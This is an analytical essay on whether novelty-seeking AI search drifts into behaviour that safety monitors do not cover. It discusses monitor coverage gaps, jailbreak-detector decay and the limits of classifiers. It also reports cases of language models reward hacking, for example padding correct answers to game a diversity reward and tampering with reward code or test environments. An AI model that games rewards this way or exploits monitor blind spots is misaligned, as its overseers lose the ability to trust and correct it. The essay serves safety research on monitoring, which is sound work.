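# Why optimizing for novel strategies drifts toward unmonitored territory

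## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Novelty-seeking methods in AI select strategies partly or wholly because they differ from earlier ones. Developers use these methods because a search guided only by reward tends to settle early on one kind of solution. Pressure toward novelty also arises without developers intending it when opponents learn to counter strategies they have already met. The worry is that this pressure pushes a system toward behaviour its safeguards do not check, since people mostly build safeguards around behaviour they have already seen.

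*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a small instance of this drift. The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it both for a correct final answer and for responses that differed from one another. An automatic checker examined only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which raised the diversity reward and went unchecked.

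For example, the model gave the right total, 110, to a question about gold and silver coins, then went on to an unrelated problem about powers of five. Chen and colleagues measured diversity by converting each response into a vector and computing the volume spanned by a group of these vectors, so changing the topic after the answer counted as much as solving the problem in a new way. When they scaled the diversity reward by how closely a response resembled its question, the model appended material that looked related, such as a problem about Bobby's dog after one about Bobby's lunch breaks. The padding did not occur when they replaced the checker with a reward model, a second network that grades the whole response.

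### Behaviour space, monitors and coverage

A *behaviour space* is the set of all behaviours a search could produce, arranged so that similar behaviours lie close together. Someone must choose the *behaviour descriptor*, the measured features used to judge similarity. For example, two robot vacuum cleaners that clean the same floor by different routes behave identically if the descriptor records only the area cleaned, but may be far apart if it records the route. The *novelty score* of a behaviour is its distance from behaviours the search has already produced, usually the average distance to the nearest few. The *archive* is the stored record of those earlier behaviours.

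Every descriptor leaves something out. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for edits to a worked solution that exploit weaknesses in a process reward model, which grades reasoning step by step. The search sorts edits into a grid of five kinds by five sizes and keeps the strongest in each cell. This is a *quality-diversity search*, one that keeps the best candidate of each kind. The paper warns that the grid does not cover the space of possible edits, because two edits in one cell can differ a great deal in meaning and new kinds may fall outside the grid. A full archive, with a candidate in every cell, is therefore weak evidence that the search has covered the whole behaviour space.

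A *monitor* is any safeguard, such as a classifier, rule, test or human reviewer, that inspects behaviour and flags what is not allowed. Its *coverage* is the part of behaviour space where it reliably catches what it should, and the rest is the *uncovered region*. For example, a filter that blocks a list of forbidden words covers the spellings on the list, while misspellings lie in the uncovered region.

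Monitoring coverage is uneven in practice. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as detectors of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the measured objective without doing what its designer intended. Four of the stronger detectors correctly judged 98–100% of cases where a model had tampered with the code that computes its reward, but only 54–72% of cases where a model had manipulated the surrounding test environment, though the second set held at most 43 examples. Their accuracy was also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on long records of tool use than on other material. The share of real hacks they caught, which is what matters for coverage, was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the tool-use records differ from the rest in several ways, so length or tool use alone may not be the cause. Whether a region with 72% accuracy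 counts as covered depends on the threshold for "reliably", which a fair test has to fix before the search begins.

Reward hacking and uncovered behaviour overlap, but they are not the same. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt, punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. A camera over the floor might catch this at once, in which case the behaviour is covered. A new cleaning route that involves no reward hacking may still be impossible for any monitor to assess.

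*Red teaming* means searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that somebody can fix the failures. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The search for exploitable edits to worked solutions is an example. Red teamers want their search to reach the uncovered region, so a method that drifts there is working as intended.

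### Where the pressure toward novelty comes from

The clearest source is an explicit novelty reward. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure *novelty search*, which selects candidates only by novelty score, from optimization that adds novelty to an ordinary objective to help the search escape dead ends. Language-model developers mostly use the mixed form. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), only correct answers earn novelty credit, and they earn more if their reasoning looks less familiar to a frozen earlier copy of the model.

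Developers expect such bonuses to cause problems. According to *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems, which encourages reward hacking. The paper's training method therefore caps the diversity reward and grants it only for correct solutions. In the coin problem, the cap would have limited the reward for padding, but the correctness condition would have had no effect because the answer was already right when the padding began.

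Competition can produce novel strategies even when the reward has no term for novelty. Opponents know how to answer familiar moves, so players tend to win with moves their opponents have not prepared for. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself and found winning moves that human professionals would rarely have chosen. When several players learn at once, the best strategy for each keeps changing. But novelty in a game is relative to what the opponent knows, and the monitor may know different things, so a move that surprises the opponent may already be familiar to the monitor.

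An *open-ended system* is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues define the term relative to an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and tries to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the expected value. The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

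E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

So an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on, a condition that bears directly on monitors nobody updates. The sequence is learnable if a longer history always helps: for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer when it is both novel and learnable to that observer. The learnability condition is meant to exclude noise. A television that shows random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns the distribution. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

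Under this definition, open-endedness depends on who is observing and for how long. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, an agent that learned from a huge collection of simulated tasks, was open-ended to a human observer for about a month of training before its novelty levelled off. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They would instead measure how much useful information an agent needs to reach each level of reward. Their objection matters less for coverage than for harm, since a useless strategy can still escape a monitor, but selection tends to discard strategies that do not work.

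### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to set out the safety worry about open-ended search. They argue that the designer of such a search influences the result indirectly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone running an open-ended search chooses incentives and surroundings and hopes that something valuable emerges. Evolution similarly favored survival and reproduction, and eventually produced people who use birth control. The paper compares the designer to the regulator of an economy. It describes one imagined society that shares all research freely, and so makes discoveries it will regret, and another in which a central agency directs every scientist and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues did not know whether anyone could resolve this tension between freedom and control, and they offered few confident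 recommendations.

Their argument is about what a search produces and barely addresses where monitors are weak. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, where they write that seeking diversity "can inadvertently drive exploration into unsafe or misaligned regions". But theirs is a position paper, with no experiment that isolates the effect, and "unsafe" is again not the same as "unmonitored".

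### Three versions of the claim

People who say that novelty-seeking drifts toward unmonitored territory may mean any of three things, and the evidence each would need is quite different.

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: novelty-seeking search reaches uncovered regions | The search produces behaviour in places where the monitor misses violations | A long search keeps finding new behaviour, all of it within coverage |
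| Middle: it spends more of its effort there than reward-only search | With the same start, budget and monitor, the novelty-seeking run puts a larger share of its candidates there | The shares are equal, or the reward-only run has the larger one |
| Strong: it prefers uncovered regions to covered regions that are equally new | Among candidates equal in novelty (and in reward, if reward counts), the search selects uncovered ones more often | It selects both at the same rate, or favours covered ones |

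The weak claim is easy to satisfy, because random search with enough attempts would also leave the monitor's coverage, unless the behaviour space is small or the monitor checks something that no behaviour can get around. A tester still cannot confirm the claim from the monitor's silence alone, since the monitor should also stay silent when behaviour is harmless. The tester has to plant known violations near the new behaviour and see whether the monitor catches them. This is simple in the coin problem, because anything could have followed the answer.

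Testing the middle claim requires a comparison with reward-only search, and the result could go either way. The vacuum cleaner with the punctured bag found its loophole without a novelty bonus. If the reward favours an uncovered behaviour, a reward-only search may settle on it, while a novelty-seeking one moves on to other behaviours, some of them covered. The padding that Chen and colleagues describe is only suggestive, since they illustrate it with examples and do not compare its frequency with and without the diversity reward.

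The strong claim can be true only if information about the monitor influences selection. A novelty score contains no such information unless the descriptor happens to track the monitor's coverage. *Removal*, meaning that developers discard or penalize strategies because a monitor flagged them, would supply it. An experiment on the strong claim therefore has to record whether the monitor only observes strategies or also affects which ones survive.

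### From uncovered to harmful

None of the three claims is about harm. Engineers who work on automated driving already treat harm as a separate question. Their standard, ISO 21448, classifies driving situations by whether they are safe and, separately, by whether anyone knows about them, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software flags a generated layout as unknown and unsafe when it makes a simulated vehicle or robot breach its safety limits. Engineers study the layout, which makes it known and unsafe, and then work on it until the risk is acceptable. "Uncovered" is close to "unknown" in this scheme, though a company can know about a hazard that its monitor misses.

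New behaviour can be useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system proposed training methods to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One version of the experiment accepted only proposals that a second model rated as surprising. The best methods from this version were much more novel than the best unfiltered ones, reduced sycophancy more, and did about as well on power seeking. The filter did not change the objective, so this is evidence about novelty under a measured goal and only weak evidence about pure novelty search.

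A search leads to harm only if harmful strategies exist in the uncovered region, the search finds them, and selection retains them. The expected number of harmful strategies that survive undetected is roughly the number of candidates, times the share that falls in the uncovered region, times the fraction of those that are harmful and missed, times the fraction of those that selection retains. The three claims concern only the share of candidates that falls in the uncovered region.

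Retention is easy to overlook. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied populations of language-model agents that leave artifacts for one another. It found that some conditions produced more novel but simpler artifacts, and that when artifacts did not build on earlier ones, novelty did not accumulate or shape what came later. A dangerous strategy that appears once in a simulation and then vanishes may therefore have no effect.

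In the physical world, a single trial can cause harm. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot controller that damages the robot during evaluation, whether or not the search keeps the controller. As a test, they propose discovering as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

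## Where a search for novelty goes

The middle and strong claims are about how a search divides its effort, so they depend on its rule for which candidates to keep. The simplest case is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that holds a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them and keeps only some. In the paper, the candidates were small neural networks that each steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time.

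### The algorithm

One round goes as follows.

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour. In the maze this is just the point where the robot stands when time runs out.
2. Measure the distance from that behaviour to the others in the current population and in the archive. The average of the k smallest distances is the novelty score.
3. Let the candidates with the highest scores reproduce.
4. Add a behaviour to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
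5. Alter the survivors at random to produce new candidates, and start again.

Written as a formula, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is its nearest neighbour in behaviour space, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley used a population of 250 and set k to 15. Their archive threshold adjusted itself, falling by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition and rising by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time.

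A small case can be scored by hand with k = 2. Suppose earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), and the exit of the maze is at (0, 5). Two new robots finish:

| Robot | Ends at | Two smallest distances | Novelty score | Distance to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| B | (0, 4) | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A search rewarded for approaching the exit keeps B, while novelty search keeps A. Once A's end point is in the archive, a third robot that stops at (4, 3) has distances of 0 and 3 and scores only 1.5, so the spot where B finished now scores higher. Visiting a place makes it less rewarding, which keeps the search moving.

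If a camera watched the point (4, 3), robot A would still score 3.5. The search also has no map of the empty places. As Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) explain in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, the search cannot deliberately generate a novel behaviour. It can only alter candidates, measure how new the results are, and build on the newest.

### Why Lehman and Stanley dropped the objective

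Lehman and Stanley wanted to avoid what researchers in evolutionary computation call deception, where a reasonable measure of progress leads a search into a dead end. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart, the direct way to get free, achieves nothing. The fingers first have to be pushed together, which looks like a step backward. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient.

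Novelty search rewards behavior that differs from what has been tried before, even if it is a step away from the goal. A two-legged robot trained this way falls over at first, then earns credit for falling over differently. Once it has used up the easy ways to fall, the remaining way to do something new is to stay upright for a while.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two mazes. In the harder one, which had dead ends close to the exit, it produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm succeeded in 3 runs when it rewarded robots for approaching the exit, and in 4 when it selected them at random. In the easier maze, novelty search and the reward-based version both succeeded in every run, but the reward-based version needed about three times as many evaluations.

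When Lehman and Stanley plotted where every robot in a typical run had ended, the reward-driven robots clustered around the maze's dead ends, while the novelty-driven ones were spread more evenly through it. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) reports the same contrast across three tasks. Reward-driven evolution typically explored a narrow region, and every version of novelty search explored more uniformly. Neither study included a monitor, so they establish only this difference in spread.

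### The tendency toward uniform sampling

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, claim that the algorithm "asymptotically behaves like a uniform random search process in the behavior space". In the long run, regions of equal size should therefore receive about equal numbers of samples. This is probably because a new sample scores higher when its neighbours are farther away, so selection keeps shifting effort toward sparse regions until no region is much sparser than the rest.

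This property is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. The algorithm can change only a network's weights, and the relation between weights and behaviour is complicated, so sampling weights uniformly at random would not sample behaviours uniformly.

The evidence is a model of the search, which Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked for consistency with one classic experiment. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) restates the result more narrowly, saying that the archive approaches a uniform sample when behaviour space is bounded, and the paper's maze runs showed this happening. Some support comes from outside the group. Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, found that simplified versions of the algorithm converge to an ε-net, a set of well-separated points with every place in the space within a distance ε of at least one of them.

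Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a method that keeps a record of where it has been should do better than uniform random search, since it can avoid leaving large holes. They may well be right, but it makes little difference here, because a random sample and an evenly spaced net both place points in a region roughly in proportion to its size.

The assumptions matter more. The space must have limits, the random alterations must be able to reach all of it, the distance measure must suit its shape, and the archive must be large enough. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) shows what happens when some of these fail, using a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a flat spiral. If distance is measured in a straight line, a point on an inner coil seems crowded because the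 coils beside it are close, even if points on them are far away along the spiral. The outer end seems emptier than it is. In half of the paper's settings, random alterations also tended to push candidates outward.

They ran the search 20 times in each of four settings, at first with no archive. It covered the whole spiral only when the distance followed the curve and the alterations had no outward bias. An archive could correct both faults, but not a small one. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed, and consistent success took more than 1,000. With an unlimited archive the population moved outward, came back toward the centre, and moved out again in ever smaller swings. (Lehman and Stanley had described the archive as a way to prevent such backtracking. Salehi and colleagues conclude that a large archive helps partly by causing it.)

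So a novelty search can favour the edge of a behaviour space for a long time, for reasons unrelated to any monitor. If the unmonitored region lies at the edge, it will receive a disproportionate share of samples. This would still not establish the strong claim, because behaviours at the edge score as more novel under the chosen distance measure.

### Which candidates survive

The uniform result describes where candidates end up in the behaviour space. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) examines what kind of candidate the search keeps. The paper defines *evolvability* as how much of the behaviour space a candidate's altered offspring reach and how evenly they are spread over that part.

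They measured this in a mathematical toy problem, a maze, and a task where a robot arm pushes a ball. In the two robot tasks, they divided the space of outcomes into 2,500 cells, bred 5,000 extra offspring from each candidate, and counted the cells where at least one landed. They compared novelty search with selection by reward, random selection, and a search that rewarded distance from the area already explored.

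Offspring of the novelty-driven candidates reached more cells and filled them more evenly, even long after the population had reached the edges of the space. The surviving candidates were also young and ended far from where their parents had ended. Doncieux and colleagues explain that a parent survives by landing in a sparse area, but its arrival makes that area less sparse, so its offspring have to land in another sparse area, probably a distant one. Lineages that can make such jumps persist. By contrast, once the search that rewarded distance from the explored area reached the borders, it favoured candidates whose offspring stayed there, and evolvability fell.

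To test the explanation, the researchers let a novelty search run, then replaced its population with random candidates and froze the set of behaviours used to measure novelty. Evolvability dropped and stayed low. In control runs, where they replaced the population but let the set keep changing, evolvability soon recovered.

"Inevitable" is too strong. Earlier experiments with walking robots and narrow mazes found lower evolvability under novelty search than under reward-based search. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that those candidates were too fragile to get from one novel place to another, or that the populations were too small (25 in one of the maze studies). Results also depend on how evolvability is defined. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) describes work that instead defined it by the change in fitness from parent to offspring,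 and found that it depended heavily on the algorithm.

Where the effect does hold, it makes inspection harder in a way that the uniform result does not capture. A reviewer who approves one surviving candidate learns what that candidate does, but its next variants may behave very differently. These jumps favor no particular direction, however, so a lineage can return to monitored territory as readily as it left.

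### An illustration with 1,000 cells

In an example with invented numbers, a behaviour space is divided into 1,000 equal cells, and a monitor covers 300 of them. A reward-only search finds a good solution in the covered part and stays near it, taking 5% of its samples from uncovered cells. A search that samples uniformly takes 70% of its samples from uncovered cells, because 700 of the 1,000 cells are uncovered. Out of 10,000 samples, the uniform search takes 7,000 from uncovered cells and the reward-only search takes 500.

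Suppose that a fraction u of the samples is uniform and the rest follow the reward-only pattern. The uncovered share is then

0.05 + 0.65u,

which rises from 5% to 70% as u goes from 0 to 1. Nothing in the search responds to being unseen. It leaves the covered cells because it was concentrated there to begin with, and most of the other cells happen to be uncovered.

The uncovered share rises until it settles at 70%. It may exceed that for a time, since a search that has just filled the 300 covered cells will find most of its novelty in the 700 uncovered ones, but the covered cells then become the sparse ones and the share falls back. If the search preferred uncovered cells, picking each one twice as often as each covered cell, the share would settle at 1,400/1,700, or about 82%. Such a preference would have to come from something other than the novelty score, such as the removal of flagged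 strategies.

Novelty alone can therefore support the weak and middle claims, but not the strong one, and even the middle claim depends on the starting figures. If the reward led into an uncovered loophole and the reward-only search spent 95% of its samples there, uniform sampling would lower the share outside coverage to 70%. If the monitor covered 900 cells, a uniform search would spend only 10% of its samples outside coverage.

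The levelling-off also requires a reference set that is updated as the search proceeds. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* uses a frozen copy of the model, so behaviour far from that copy stays new however often the model repeats it, and nothing moves the search back toward an even spread. If developers had built the monitor around the familiar behaviour that the copy produces, the uncovered share could remain above 70% indefinitely. Even then, the search would respond only to distance from the copy and would have no reason to choose an uncovered behaviour over a covered one at the same distance.

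### What the descriptor leaves out

The cells in the illustration are cells of the behaviour descriptor, and a monitor may check something else. Suppose the descriptor records where a robot finishes and the monitor flags robots that scrape the walls. Two robots that finish in the same corner get the same novelty score even if only one scraped a wall on the way. The novelty score neither rewards nor penalizes scraping directly, so how often it happens depends on which routes the random alterations produce.

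In the opposite case, the descriptor varies easily in ways that do not matter. Doncieux and colleagues point out that if the descriptor were the robot's final orientation, a robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot and never explore the maze. The padding after the coin problem was the same kind of easy variation.

Kistemaker and Whiteson explain that once the search has found one candidate, any other that maps to the same behaviour no longer counts as new and is less likely to reproduce. This saves effort if the two would have had similar descendants, but otherwise the search may overlook a whole line of development. Lehman and Stanley had tested both outcomes in the hard maze. They overlaid grids of varying fineness and treated all end points in a square as the same behaviour. Even the worst of these, a four-by-four grid, only made the search about three times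 slower. But when they used distance from the exit as the descriptor, which merged places on opposite sides of the maze, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs.

Someone has to choose these features, and the choice decides what "uniform" means. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticizes novelty search in general because its exploration relies on the practitioner's beliefs about which differences matter. The weights given to the features also have an effect. In the resource-sharing task of *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, one weighting moved effort toward high-reward behaviour, while the version without it explored most evenly. With the same monitor and the same space of candidates, a measured share of 70% under one descriptor could easily be 40% under another.

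### Spaces too large to fill

Uniform sampling is a limiting case, and in many spaces no search gets near it. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze so that robots could wander off into open ground. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for searching for reward. A robot could always end somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". A space without limits has no uniform distribution to approach, so the 70% in the illustration has no counterpart there.

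A bounded space with many features is hardly better. If each feature has ten levels, six features make a million cells, and a run of 250,000 evaluations (the length Lehman and Stanley used) can visit at most a quarter of them. Bowman and Grindrod grew archives by adding random variations one at a time. The spheres around their points filled about 43% of the space in two dimensions but 0.5% in six, where the best known packing would fill 37%. Distance also becomes less informative. Salehi and colleagues note that in high dimensions the nearest and farthest neighbours of a point are often almost equally far away, and that most published descriptors have fewer than eight dimensions. When the archive is too small for the space, the search can keep revisiting the same places, because those no longer recorded in the archive count as new again.

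An experiment by Lehman and Stanley seems to point the other way. They recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave a descriptor with 400 dimensions, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before, though it can have covered only a tiny fraction of that space. They attribute this to the order of the search, which starts from very small networks and adds parts gradually, so simple and regular routes tend to appear before chaotic ones. The result comes from a single maze, but it suggests that in a large space the starting point and the available changes determine where a search goes.

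Suppose a monitor is reliable only when every one of 30 independent features lies within the middle 90% of its range. It covers 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the space, so about 96% of the candidates in a uniform search would fall outside. But no search will be uniform over 30 features. A search that starts deep inside the covered region and changes its candidates slightly each time may end before it leaves, while one with the same novelty score that starts near the edge may leave in the first generation.

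## Why monitors cover familiar behaviour best

A search that spreads out leaves a monitor's coverage only if most of that coverage is near the search's starting point. It probably is, because people base monitors on behaviour they have seen or foreseen, and much of what they have seen comes from systems they already run.

### Where coverage comes from

Developers train a classifier on past cases labelled as allowed or not, so it works best on the kinds of cases that have many examples. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares safety classifiers across the policies of real platforms. It found that their performance differed widely between categories of risk, and suggests that developers had given some risks too little attention.

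Someone has to foresee a harm before writing a rule against it, but they don't need examples of it, so rules can sometimes reach further than classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that judges content against a written policy. The company recommends it for emerging harms and for risks with too few samples to train a good classifier. But according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate.

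Human reviewers rely on experience. They may notice odd behaviour that no rule mentions, but they will find it harder to tell whether it is harmful if they have never seen its consequences.

Developers mostly write tests for failures they know about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added monitoring of whole task records before restoring limited access.

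All four kinds of monitor therefore rely on past cases, which are also what an archive records. A novelty score rewards behaviour that differs from the archive, while a monitor tends to be reliable on behaviour similar to the cases it is based on. If the archive contains those same cases, behaviour that scores high on novelty also tends to be poorly monitored.

The cases in a search's archive often differ from the examples used to build a monitor. The archive holds what one search has produced, whether or not anyone has judged it, while the monitor's examples may come from other systems or from red teaming. A monitor built from red teaming may be strongest on attacks that ordinary users almost never attempt. "Familiar" here means familiar to the people who built the monitor, and such behaviour can be new to the search.

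### The uncovered share as a formula

A formula makes the link between effort and coverage exact. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure its terms across the whole behaviour space of a real system. Divide the space into N cells. Let p(x) be the share of search effort that goes into cell x, and let c(x) be the monitor's coverage there, from 0 if it misses every violation to 1 if it catches them all. The uncovered share of the search is

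U = Σ p(x) · (1 − c(x)).

The shares p(x) add up to 1, so their mean is 1/N. The covariance of effort and coverage is the mean of p(x) · c(x) minus the product of the two means. Multiplying by N and rearranging gives

U = 1 − mean(c) − N · Cov(p, c).

The term 1 − mean(c) is the uncovered share of an even search. The covariance is positive when effort is concentrated where coverage is high, and a positive covariance makes U smaller. In the earlier example with 1,000 cells, mean coverage was 0.3. The reward-only search had an uncovered share of 5%, so N · Cov(p, c) was 0.65. It was zero for the even search and about −0.12 for the search that picked uncovered cells twice as often.

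If the monitor stays the same, effort shifts toward uncovered regions exactly when the covariance between effort and coverage falls. The correlation coefficient can miss this shift because it ignores how concentrated the effort is. For example, if a search moves halfway from its starting pattern to an even spread, the covariance halves but the correlation coefficient doesn't change.

The covariance probably starts out positive for most monitors, since developers collect examples of what their system already does most. Almost any later change in behaviour can lower it, whether the change comes from a new group of users or a reward-only search that finds a loophole. A search for novelty is an especially persistent source of change because it keeps moving to new behaviour.

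### Unpredictable behaviour may still be detectable

There is also a formal argument that fixed safeguards fall behind. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make it in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their position paper on open-ended agents. They start from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, under which a frozen observer always meets something harder to predict later on. They then assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. It follows that the system will always go on to produce something to which the frozen observer gave a lower probability.

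Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus. When the system starts running, nobody can foresee what it will discover or whether it will be safe. They conclude that this unpredictability undermines risk management, and that tests of a system's alignment go out of date as the system evolves.

A frozen monitor does not necessarily get worse, because detecting a violation does not require predicting the artifact. It only requires looking at the finished artifact and answering one question about it. In the same way, anyone can check whether a lottery ticket matches the winning numbers, even though nobody could have predicted them.

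The difference shows up in the mathematics if the observer's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the artifact, a common choice. Let A be the artifact and V the correct verdict on it, allowed or forbidden. Since the artifact determines the verdict,

−log P(A) = −log P(V) − log P(A | V).

The left side can grow without limit while the verdict term stays constant. For example, a system could write increasingly strange poems while the share containing a stolen password stayed at one in a hundred. A monitor that searched for the password would work as well on the last poem as on the first. Even the verdict term overstates the monitor's difficulty, because it measures how hard the verdict is to guess before the poem is written.

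The novelty condition also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will eventually fail. It requires the frozen observer's error to keep rising, but each rise can be smaller than the last. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on meet the condition but never reach 2, so a monitor that tolerated errors up to 2 would never fail. Predictable behaviour can also escape a monitor. The checker in the coin problem would have missed the padding even if everyone had expected it.

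The argument is stronger for decisions made before a system runs. A company that approves a system in advance has to predict what the system will do, and its tests can cover only the behaviour they elicit. For a monitor that inspects behaviour after it happens, the argument also has to assume that the monitor makes more mistakes on behaviour unlike its past cases. That assumption is plausible for a classifier, and researchers can test it by measuring error rates.

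### How classifiers do on unfamiliar inputs

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how well a safety classifier detects newer jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained the classifier on the first month of data and then stopped updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

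The timeline is partly a reconstruction. About 3,000 of the prompts were based on 76 jailbreaks from one website, and the researchers used visitors' votes to estimate how often people would have tried each one on a given day. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the increase reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular rather than attempts to avoid detection.

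The frozen detector lost about five percentage points over a few months of gradual change, but the loss was much larger for attacks of a different kind. People wrote the jailbreaks in the dataset, so Piet and colleagues also tested two types of machine-generated attack. Even a version of the detector that they retrained every week caught just 10% of one type and 14% of the other, counting only attacks that produced harmful output.

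*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers on prompts from unfamiliar sources rather than unfamiliar dates. Fomin trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using a language model's internal activations, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual test, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a classifier scored an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the score was 0.912. The gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

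The classifiers were more erratic on unfamiliar data than the average shows. On the six datasets that allowed a direct comparison, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. One set of attacks on tool-using agents was new to every classifier tested on it, yet the classifier built on one language model caught 98.9% of them and one built on another caught none. Developers who tested only on familiar sources could not have predicted which result they would get.

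Some of the errors were false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of a dataset of harmless office e-mail when other e-mails from the same source were in the training data, and 17.4% when they were not. A monitor can therefore flag behaviour because it is unfamiliar, as well as miss it. This complicates the claim about drift, especially where developers discard whatever a monitor flags.

A likely explanation is that the classifiers partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the dataset was enough to label the prompt correctly, and another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcuts the study had identified changed the score by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies failed to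 close the gap.

Training a monitor to catch one kind of misbehaviour can make it miss more of another. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognize code that breaks safety or permission rules. Its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code, which is much the same as reward hacking, rose to 86%. When they used their full training set of 153,581 examples, the miss rate for specification gaming was 70%, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

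These figures show why a monitor's average coverage is a poor guide to how much of a search it covers. Suppose a search puts 20% of its effort into rule-breaking code and 80% into specification gaming, and the untrained monitor misses 59% of the first and 49% of the second. Training on rule-breaking code lowers the average miss rate from 54% to 43%, but the share of this search that the monitor misses rises from 51% to about 69%, because the monitor gets better at catching rule-breaking code but worse at catching specification gaming, which makes up most of the search.

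Yang and colleagues kept misses low almost everywhere by training a monitor on examples of sycophancy and bias, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless behaviour. A fair measurement of coverage therefore has to limit false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything would have perfect coverage.

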